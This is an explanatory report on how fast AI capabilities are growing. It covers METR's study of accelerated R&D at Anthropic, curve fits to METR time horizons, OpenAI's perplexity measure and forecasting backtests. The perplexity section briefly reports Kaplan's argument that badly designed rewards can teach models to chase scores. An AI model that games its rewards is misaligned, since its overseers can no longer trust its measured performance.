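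Whitfill and colleagues' model can account for one discovery of this kind. Reasoning would count as a sudden rise in A, which raises the horizon, and the horizon then grows at its old rate. The faster growth would be temporary, even if companies took a long time to exploit the discovery. The model fits less well if growth stays fast, or speeds up again, while compute keeps growing at the same rate. METR found evidence of a second speed-up when it examined Anthropic in 2026.

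### METR's study of Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. Its staff had examined the company's internal data from August 12 to October 29. According to METR's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, measures of algorithmic efficiency and Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

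METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate draws on three unreleased models, which the Indian Express reports Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times without the newest models.

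METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration that began in late 2025. Its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration applies only to October 2026, and it thinks other causes probably played a large part at the start. Luisa Rodriguez explains in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that METR did not think they could explain why it lasted.

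Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview supports the view that the causes of capability gains have changed over time. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, quotes the company as saying that it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research. It had interviewed the people responsible, who said that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. If that is right, AI assistance became the main cause only after Mythos Preview was available for research.

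### Did a larger model cause the speed-up?

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed an explanation that gives compute a larger role. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier Claude models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that, after allowing for this jump, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute. A company can increase its compute steadily for years and still release one unusually large model after a series of smaller ones. Scores would then jump even though the long-run growth of compute had not changed.

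Anthropic's scores from early 2026 fit Ord's explanation well. The company placed Mythos Preview 5.8 index points above its earlier trend line, which was rising 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model from a smaller class, was only 1.0 point above that line, within the margin of error. If better methods had caused the whole jump, the smaller model should have benefited too.

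*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers the same possibility. It guesses that Anthropic trained Mythos with about 10^27 operations, close to Epoch AI's long-run industry trend for a model of that date. The run may still have been unusually large for Anthropic, whose earlier models were smaller. If so, the post argues, later models might fall back to slower growth.

The evidence from later in the year fits this explanation less well. Adding the three unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 times, but a single jump followed by ordinary growth should have lowered it. METR also repeated its analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and without some models, and almost every version showed progress at about twice the old rate. Rodriguez adds that METR got 1.97 from the private data behind Anthropic's August risk report, which had put the speed-up below 2.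 KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version of that report understated the acceleration.

The benchmark scores may also misrepresent general progress. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its rivals tuned their models more closely to the tests. It also warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. The index covers tasks with checkable answers, and progress on other work may have sped up less. However, METR notes that growth in mathematics scores hardly sped up even as AI began to solve famous open problems, so the index may miss some real gains.

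### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the study. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic had also turned down a few of METR's requests for data. METR could say whether its conclusions depended on redacted material, and says they do, but it could not show why it settled on 80%.

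Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and show other developers how to go faster. These are reasonable grounds for secrecy, but they mean the evidence most useful to forecasters is the least likely to become public.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris pointed out in reply to Ord that the benchmark scores were the only part of METR's analysis that Anthropic had left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. According to Rodriguez, METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. But METR also writes that much of this evidence can plausibly be read in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can partly check the rate of progress,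 but not the share of it that METR credits to AI. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the rate with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, and came away convinced.

Staff reports are a poor substitute for the missing evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using its best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. One researcher told METR, more specifically, that the team had found some promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked.

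### What the speed-up does to the compute model

METR had not expected to find a large acceleration. It explains that research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so a marked speed-up would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input (summary in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

Suppose training compute grows 4× a year and methods improve 3.5× a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, so that effective compute grows 14× a year. For capability to grow 1.9 times as fast with the same elasticity, effective compute would have to grow about 150× a year (14^1.9). If training compute still grew only 4× a year, methods would have to improve about 38× a year.

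Better methods could come from more experiment compute or, in models that count labor, from more research labor, which has an estimated weight of 0.67 at OpenAI. The table shows how much either input would have to rise suddenly to produce the faster progress, if returns to research effort are proportional (λ = 1 in the equations).

| Speed-up in capability growth | Improvement in methods needed, per year | Extra experiment compute, if only compute matters | Extra research labor, if its weight is 0.67 |
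|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5× | None | None |
| 1.4× (Ord) | 10× | 1.8 times as much | 2.5 times as much |
| 1.9× (METR) | 38× | 2.9 times as much | 4.9 times as much |

These increases come on top of the inputs' usual growth, and the parameter values are very uncertain. Still, the table shows how the compute model could be defended. METR's published finding rules out faster growth in training compute but gives no figure for experiment compute. If Anthropic had moved a much larger share of its chips to experiments, or acquired many more chips, methods could have improved faster without help from AI. The company's compute spending reportedly doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026. However, METR saw internal compute figures and still credited AI with most of the speed-up, so this explanation holds only if METR misread data that outsiders can't see.

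If METR is right, the simple proportional rule is wrong for Anthropic in 2026. Capability growth almost doubled while compute growth stayed the same, so the ratio between them, which the rule treats as constant, almost doubled too. A forecaster who had estimated that ratio from data up to 2025 would have predicted about half of Anthropic's progress.

Models that count AI labor can explain the change more naturally, because AI labor can grow quickly while training compute keeps to its trend. The amount of AI labor would have to be large, however. Anthropic estimated that by August Claude was carrying out about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish, under human supervision. By the rule in Thomas Kwa's model, automating a quarter of all tasks raises the labor on each remaining task by only a third. Most of the increase in the table would therefore have to come from people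 working faster with AI on tasks they still do themselves. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. The timing also fits, since the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours.

These models can also be tested. A single increase in research labor speeds up progress only for a while, because each further improvement is harder to find. To keep its present pace without faster compute growth, Anthropic would need its AI systems to keep adding labor. If those systems stop improving as research assistants, or if experiments have to wait for chips, progress should slow back toward the rate that compute supports. If progress stays this fast after AI's contribution levels off, it must have some other cause.

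### Moore's law and Wright's law

Forecasters of other technologies met the problem of separating time from inputs long before AI. Moore's law, in its general form, holds that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = a × e^(−m × t)

Wright's law takes its name from Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer who studied the cost of aircraft in 1936. It holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, Q, doubles:

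cost = b × Q^(−w)

Moore's law makes progress depend on the date, while Wright's makes it depend on experience. But if cumulative production grows exponentially, so that Q = e^(g × t), Wright's law becomes

cost = b × e^(−w × g × t)

which is Moore's law with m equal to w × g. No amount of data on smoothly growing production could tell them apart.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared Wright's law, Moore's law and several others. Using cost and production data for 62 technologies, they tested how well each law would have predicted later costs from earlier ones. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. They found that the date predicted costs well largely because production had tended to grow exponentially, so the date closely tracked production.

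Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production growth slows. Suppose cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%. Under either law, cost falls by about 11% a year, to 33% of its original level after ten years. If production then starts to double only every four years, Moore's law predicts that cost will fall to 33% of its new starting level over the next ten years, while Wright's law predicts 57%. AI forecasters face the same choice if compute growth slows, and the past accuracy of extrapolating from time alone does not help them make it.

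A forum discussion of METR's chart included the claim that transistor counts tracked the passage of time slightly better than they tracked the semiconductor industry's investment. One objection was that investment in chips had grown much more steadily than investment in AI.

The slightly better fit against the date is weak evidence that inputs don't matter. Investment is hard to measure, and spending on a new factory or process may take years to affect the chips on sale, so progress would scatter more when plotted against investment than against the date, even if investment caused all of it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s, which means research effort grew by roughly 7% a year. Steadily growing inputs with diminishing returns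 produce a straight line against the date, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. The history of chips doesn't show what would have happened if research effort had stopped growing.

### Wartime production as a natural experiment

In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and J. Doyne Farmer studied American military production during the Second World War. In peacetime, lower costs attract more buyers, so cost and production affect each other, much as capability and investment do in AI. During the war, the government ordered aircraft, ships and vehicles because it needed them to fight, not because they had become cheaper. Orders also rose and fell abruptly, which made a product's cumulative output easier to distinguish from the passage of time.

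The researchers could therefore estimate the effects of experience and of time separately. They attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to each, so neither Moore's law nor Wright's law was sufficient by itself. Without the extra production, costs would still have fallen, but only about half as fast.

If the same split applied to AI, halving the growth rate of compute would cut the growth rate of the time horizon by a quarter, lengthening its doubling time from seven months to a little over nine. The elasticity of 0.45 in the Llama and Qwen test gives almost the same result, 9.5 months, if other causes of progress continue at their old rate. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because learning to build bombers in a factory has little in common with training neural networks, and a wartime economy had many sources of improvement that didn't depend on any one factory's output.

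That difference matters if growth in compute slows. A manufacturer whose orders stopped growing could still benefit from better machine tools and materials developed elsewhere. Similarly, a single AI laboratory that ran short of chips could learn from methods its rivals published or released. If the whole industry slowed at once, much of that outside progress would slow too, because the rivals run their experiments on the same kinds of chips. The wartime estimate would then understate the effect of the slowdown.

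## Which curve the capability data support

Forecasters who agree about next year can still disagree by years about later milestones, because some expect the trend to stay straight on a log scale and others expect it to bend upward or level off. METR's time horizons are the obvious data for choosing between these curves, but several of the curves fit the data about equally well. Which curve fits best also depends on the scale used to measure capability, and every scale now in use has problems.

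### Four shapes that fit about equally well

Jonas Moss reanalysed METR's results in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026). METR estimates a horizon for each AI model, then fits a line through the horizons. Moss estimated everything together with a Bayesian method, which starts from a range of plausible values for each unknown (the prior) and uses the data to narrow it (the posterior). In this analysis, each task has a difficulty that rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs, but varies between tasks of the same length. Each AI model has an ability, and abilities follow a curve over time.

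Moss tried four curves. A straight line in ability gives exponential growth in the horizon, and a quadratic gives superexponential growth. A power law can curve upward or downward, depending on its exponent, and an S-shaped curve levels off.

| Curve | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
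| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-shaped | Almost never | Almost never |

The 125-year figure comes from the AI Futures Project's work on when AI will fully automate coding. The linear and quadratic curves fit past data about equally well, but they reach that figure more than two and a half years apart.

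Moss's month appears to be a calendar month of 720 hours, not METR's 167 working hours. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the linear trend passes through about 3 hours in November 2025 if a month is 720 hours, and about 40 minutes if it is 167. METR measured 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out that month, so only the 720-hour definition makes sense. On METR's definition, the linear trend would reach one month around the end of 2027.

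The data count against growth that has been gradually slowing, because the fitted power law bends upward. The S-shaped curve still fits because it also bends upward before it levels off. Moss also tried a fifth curve, on which ability becomes infinite at some date. The estimated date barely moved from the prior, so METR's results contain almost no information about it.

Claude Mythos Preview came out after the fit. The linear trend gives about 6 hours for March 2026, below the 8.5-hour lower bound of METR's interval for the model. The gap is mild evidence for an upward bend. But Opus 4.5 was already a factor of 1.6 above the line, and the best model at any given time will usually be above a line fitted to many models.

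### How statisticians compare the fits

A curve with more parameters can usually follow past data more closely, even if the extra bends only match noise. Moss therefore scored each curve on results that the fit had not used:

score = Σ log p(yᵢ | all results except yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is one result, and p is the probability that the fitted curve gives it. A higher score is better, and a curve that has fitted noise will score worse because it predicts the missing results badly. The four curves' total scores, each summed over what must be thousands of results, differed by at most about 6 points.

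This test does little to distinguish between curve shapes, though. After one result is left out, the same AI model's results on other tasks still show how capable it is, so the curve over time adds little to the prediction. A better test is to leave out the newest models and predict their results from those of older models, which is close to what Epoch AI did when it looked for an acceleration.

A METR researcher replied that the alternative curves would probably fit badly if the data went back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law would fit best. Moss refitted the curves to all the data and found that their scores then differed by only about 3 points. Including the older models also added a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well.

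A piecewise fit, made of two straight lines that meet at a break, deals with the kink directly. Researchers often compare such fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 log L

L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the curve, k is the number of parameters, and a lower AIC is better. On METR's frontier models, a quadratic has a lower AIC than a single line, and two lines have the lowest. The best-fitting break between the two lines is in March 2024 for 50% horizons and April 2024 for 80% horizons.

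With so few models, the ordinary AIC favors extra parameters too readily. A standard correction adds 2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1), where k is the number of parameters and n is the number of data points. A single line has three parameters (two for the line and one for the scatter), and two joined lines have five. With 15 models, the second line would have to cut the squared errors by 23% to be worth including under the ordinary AIC, and by 43% with the correction. Even the correction doesn't fully account for the search for the best break date.

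A good piecewise fit also doesn't settle the main forecasting question, which is whether growth will keep speeding up. A quadratic implies that it will, while a piecewise fit implies that it sped up once. Suppose the horizon now doubles every four months. A year later it will have grown 8-fold if the doubling time stays constant, and about 10-fold if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. METR's measurements are too noisy to show that difference. After 18 months the figures are 23-fold and 51-fold, a gap just over METR's typical error of a factor of two.

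### What a tenfold gain is worth

These comparisons assume that a tenfold rise in the horizon always represents the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models by replacing the logarithm of human time with a flexible function f:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α is the AI model's ability, and β is a slope that all the models share. The function f converts human time into difficulty for an AI, and METR's method in effect assumes that f is a straight line. The fitted f is close to straight at most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical 25-minute task in the suite is only slightly harder for AI models than a typical 3-minute one.

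Suppose, as a simplified example, that ability rises by one unit a year. Each tenfold increase in human time makes a task one unit harder, except between 3 and 30 minutes, where it adds only a quarter of a unit. The time horizon then takes a year to go from 18 seconds to 3 minutes, three months to go from 3 to 30 minutes, and another year to reach 5 hours. On METR's chart this would look like a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, although ability rose at a constant rate.

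To check that the flat stretch was not noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. The flexible curve beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models, so accounting for the flat stretch changes the estimated past trend much more than the estimates for 2026.

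Nguyen and Fithian also plotted ability itself instead of converting it to time. After rescaling, ability matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly on a log scale (R² of 0.996), more closely than the pair's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better picture of general ability on its task suite than of the time horizon as METR defines it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the published horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that f could turn flat or steep again beyond a day, where there are hardly any tasks, and that a straight-line fit would not reveal it.

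In METR's January note on limitations, Thomas Kwa recommended a more flexible curve but wrote that the suite had too few tasks to support many extra parameters. METR later tried fitting a separate flexible curve to each AI model, which did not improve predictions. Nguyen and Fithian's version probably worked because all 26 models share one curve, so there are far fewer parameters to estimate for each model.

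### Uncertainty at the top of METR's scale

Only five of METR's tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. In a March 2026 note for METR, the statistician Alexander Barry examined how much the results depend on choices in the analysis. Those choices mattered most for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any model at the time.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
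|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Corrected for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, corrected for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row looks paradoxical because a better record shortens the model's 50% horizon. METR's S-shaped curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower. This lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. With the failures removed, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

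Errors in task lengths matter because METR's timings are rough. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are therefore more likely to be overestimates. To correct for this, Barry added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. The method is very uncertain, and Barry could not rule out that the true reduction in the horizons is zero, or as much as 60%.

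The private-task result depends on very few tasks. Opus 4.6 did unusually well on the five public tasks that involve open-ended machine learning research. It succeeded in every attempt at one task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

All these figures are within METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice of method. But most reasonable alternatives shorten the newest horizons and barely affect the older ones, so they make the recent trend less steep. The doubling time since GPT-4 lengthens from 4.7 months to 5.5 if Opus 4.6's horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours. The same error changes the doubling time much more over shorter periods. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with the point that a consistent error in the lengths of long tasks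 could give a false impression of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

The disagreement is wider for 80% horizons. Moss distinguishes a task of average difficulty for its length from a task picked at random. Suppose an AI model succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks of average difficulty. If half of all one-hour tasks are easier than that by three units of log-odds and half are harder by the same amount, the model succeeds on 99% of the easier tasks and 17% of the harder ones, or 58% overall. At 50% reliability the two definitions agree, because the higher success rate on easier tasks offsets the lower rate on harder ones.

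Moss's method put the 80% horizon of a model that was probably Opus 4.5 at about 110 minutes on the average task and 5 minutes on a random one, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. Moss first argued that METR had calculated the more flattering number, but withdrew the claim after METR researchers explained that their curve already includes the easy and hard tasks of each length. A statistician who works with METR also calculated the horizon for random tasks and got about twice METR's published figures. The gap probably arises because Moss included tasks whose lengths were only guesses, which makes difficulty look more varied than it is.

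The suite cannot measure horizons at higher reliability levels. Kwa estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of METR's November update that capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

### Why "exponential" depends on the scale

Some critics argue that better data would not settle which curve capability follows, because capability has no natural unit. A temperature rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as a rise from 20 to 30, but nobody has shown that equal steps on any AI scale represent equal gains in capability. Scores can still rank models, but describing a trend as exponential, linear or accelerating requires knowing the sizes of the gaps between them.

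The upgrade from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raised METR's time horizon from 289 to 719 minutes, a larger gain than all earlier AI research had produced. Few people would say the model itself improved by that much. On a logarithmic scale, the upgrade was 1.3 doublings, compared with 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. The capabilities index behaves like the logarithm of the horizon, so the two charts mostly show the same progress on different scales.

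Exponential growth in AI time horizons may also come partly from measuring tasks by how long they take people. People's completion times for a task tend to differ by multiples, so a less skilled person might take three times as long on both an easy task and a hard one. If completion time rises exponentially with difficulty, an AI whose ability rises steadily will have an exponentially growing horizon.

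Raw benchmark scores have the opposite bias, because they can't exceed 100%. Understanding AI, the newsletter Lee writes for, reports that on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores level off near 93% however capable the models are.

Epoch AI's index avoids that ceiling by assuming an S-shaped link between capability and scores. With a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 88% counts as the same gain as a rise from 88% to 98%. A slightly different curve could fit the scores about as well but give different gains.

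A trend can also change because the tests change. If a long task consists of ten steps that must all succeed, raising an AI's success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole task from 35% to 60%. Small improvements per step can therefore produce large gains on long tasks. Benchmarks moved toward long, multi-step problems at about the time that progress appeared to speed up in 2024, and METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. Part of the 2024 break in the trend may come from this change in the tests.

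Some scales are more useful than others. Employers pay for work by the hour, so human time has a practical meaning that index points lack. A forecast that AI will complete half of all month-long software tasks by a given date can be checked whichever scale is used. But the choice of scale affects the forecast itself, because extrapolation means assuming that some quantity will keep growing steadily, and steady growth on one scale speeds up or slows down on another. Epoch AI, for example, takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons before testing for acceleration. On a scale of minutes, ordinary exponential growth would count as acceleration.

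### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that depends on neither human time nor benchmarks. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, argues that companies should track how well their models predict text after pretraining. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next one. Its loss is the average surprise at what actually comes next:

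loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.99, OpenAI's figure for GPT-3.5, gives a perplexity of 2.7, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70.

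Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based partly on this number, and to cross each one only when they can monitor AI behavior well enough. OpenAI's later statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and recommends using it alongside other evaluations.

Perplexity shows a different curve of progress from the other measures. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onward, so its curve speeds up in 2026. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its own index to April 2024, when OpenAI's perplexity was nearly flat. The curves probably differ because perplexity leaves out reasoning and reinforcement learning, which produced most of OpenAI's gains in those years.

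Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan considers it a poor basis for limits. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures behind this, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

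| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart, which is more than four doublings of the time horizon if five points correspond to one doubling. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also argues that companies could game the measure, and that limiting only pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores.

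Pachocki had conceded several of these weaknesses in advance, including that perplexity misses gains from reasoning. He had also conceded that loss has a floor above zero, because text is never fully predictable, and that nobody knows where the floor is. That uncertainty bears directly on the shape of the curve. Suppose a series of models reaches losses of 0.91, 0.76 and 0.68 at equal intervals, and a forecaster measures progress by how much each step shrinks the remaining distance to the floor.

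| Assumed floor | Remaining distance | Reduction at each step | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.61, 0.46, 0.38 | 1.3×, then 1.2× | Slowing |
| 0.60 | 0.31, 0.16, 0.08 | 1.9×, then 2.0× | Steady |
| 0.65 | 0.26, 0.11, 0.03 | 2.4×, then 3.7× | Accelerating |

The same three numbers support all three shapes, and the raw losses on their own look like a slowdown.

Comparisons between models are also difficult. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which other companies can't use as a test, and loss per token depends on how a company splits text into tokens. If a new method needs 5% fewer tokens for the same text, an equally good model shows a loss about 5% higher. OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so part of the flat stretch may be an artefact if the chart does not correct for this. Toby Ord has suggested the chart's shape may be an artefact of measurement,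 though Mowshowitz doubts it. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief also objects that different companies' scores are not directly comparable.

METR's staff mostly welcomed the data. One, writing in a personal capacity as Tenobrus, was unsure that perplexity is the right measure for limits but thought it much better than compute. Tenobrus's reason was that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Kaplan's figures support that point. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

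### Task lengths inside AI companies

Records of real work offer a different check on the curves. Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmarks have a selection bias, because they include only tasks that a computer can grade as a success or a failure, which excludes much of the mess of ordinary work. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from the capabilities index are 33 times longer than the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than those inside Google.

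Such a gap can come partly from the tasks themselves. Suppose a tenth of the tasks that researchers give to AI are too vague for anyone to complete. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the AI must succeed on 89% of the others. With the typical slope of METR's curves, this cuts the 80% horizon by more than half even though the AI is no less capable. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, and the 33-fold gap remained.

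METR had already warned that horizons vary this much between kinds of work. In its January note, Kwa reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa also writes that METR's long tasks are self-contained, while most months-long projects require people to work together, so it is unclear what a months-long horizon would mean in practice.

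The internal records can't yet show which shape the trend follows. OpenAI's monthly series covers January to October 2026, which is about two doublings at METR's recent pace. Over so short a period, an exponential, a superexponential and the early part of an S-shaped curve look much the same.

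## How earlier forecasts turned out

Several curves can fit past data equally well but predict different futures, so the fairest test of a forecasting method is how well it predicts later data. Forecasters have published projections of AI compute since 2018 and many specific predictions about AI capability since 2025. Enough time has passed to check some of them.

### Testing a forecast on later data

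A researcher can test a forecasting method without waiting years by running a backtest. They fit the trend to the data available at some past date, forecast the later values, and measure the errors, on a log scale for anything that grows exponentially. With time horizons from 2019 to 2026, for example, they could fit the trend to data through 2022 and predict 2023, then add the 2023 data and predict 2024, and so on.

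The size of an error means little without a simpler method to compare it with. One common measure is skill:

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the method) / (mean squared error of the baseline)

A perfect forecasting method has a skill score of 1, a method no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. "No change" is a reasonable baseline for share prices, but almost any rising line beats it for AI. A harder baseline starts from the latest value and assumes that growth continues at its recent average rate. A model with separate terms for compute, staff and automation is worth its extra complexity only if it beats this harder baseline.

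### How far off the simple baseline should be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how large the errors of that harder baseline should be. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, follows a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + g + ε_t

Here g is the average change per year and ε is a random shock with variance σ². The forecaster doesn't know g and estimates it as the average of the last m changes. The intermediate values cancel, so only the two end points matter:

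ĝ = (y_t − y_(t−m)) / m

The forecast for τ years ahead is y_t + τ × ĝ. Subtracting it from the actual value leaves two sources of error:

error = τ × (g − ĝ) + (ε_(t+1) + … + ε_(t+τ))

The first part comes from misjudging the growth rate. The estimate ĝ averages m independent shocks, so its variance is σ²/m, and multiplying by τ turns that into σ²τ²/m. The second part is the sum of τ future shocks, with variance σ²τ. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

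variance = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

With m = 6, the formula gives these errors:

| Years ahead | Variance from future shocks | Variance from the estimated growth rate | Total | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 σ² | 0.17 σ² | 1.17 σ² | 1.08 σ |
| 5 | 5.00 σ² | 4.17 σ² | 9.17 σ² | 3.03 σ |
| 10 | 10.00 σ² | 16.67 σ² | 26.67 σ² | 5.16 σ |

One year ahead, nearly all the error comes from the next shock. Misjudged growth contributes almost half of the variance at five years and more than half beyond six. If σ is 0.5, the typical error is a factor of 1.7 after one year and 4.5 after five. Because a forecaster must also estimate σ from the same six changes (m = 6), real errors will look about 29% larger when measured against that estimate.

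### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost histories for 66 products, from transistors and solar panels to Japanese beer. They backtested forecasts for the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From every possible starting year, they estimated the growth rate from the last five changes and forecast every later year in the record. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead.

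The errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was roughly twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond explain the excess by assuming that shocks persist, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They chose the strength of this persistence to match the errors, so the good fit is partly a result of that choice. With their value and m = 6, the typical five-year error rises from 3.0σ to 3.9σ, while the one-year error barely changes.

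The random walk's forecasts were also more accurate on average than those from a line fitted against the date, especially over short periods. After a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the record of other technologies therefore favors extrapolating from the latest model over expecting progress to return to the old line.

The forecasts also improved as they used more past data, up to 16 years, the most that was tested. This counts against fitting trends only to the newest AI models, unless there is good reason to think the growth rate has changed permanently.

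The forecasts had little bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few of the records were long enough to test this. The true bias may be larger, because Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies with hindsight. They dropped 13 products without a clear downward trend in cost, such as nuclear electricity, that a forecaster at the time might have expected to improve.

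A later paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared forecasts based on the date with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. If the same holds for AI, a forecast based on compute will usually fail when one based on the date fails, so agreement between them is weak evidence that both are right.

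The formula can be applied to METR's time horizons, though only roughly. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster had larger shocks, and the fitted relation was σ = 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly rate of improvement in natural logarithms. A horizon that grows 3.4× a year has a rate of 1.22, which implies a σ of about 0.95. That rate is outside the range of the data, since the fastest technology in the set, DNA sequencing, improved at a rate of 0.84. METR's horizons have also stayed closer to their trend than a σ of 0.95 would suggest, so 0.5 may be a better guess.

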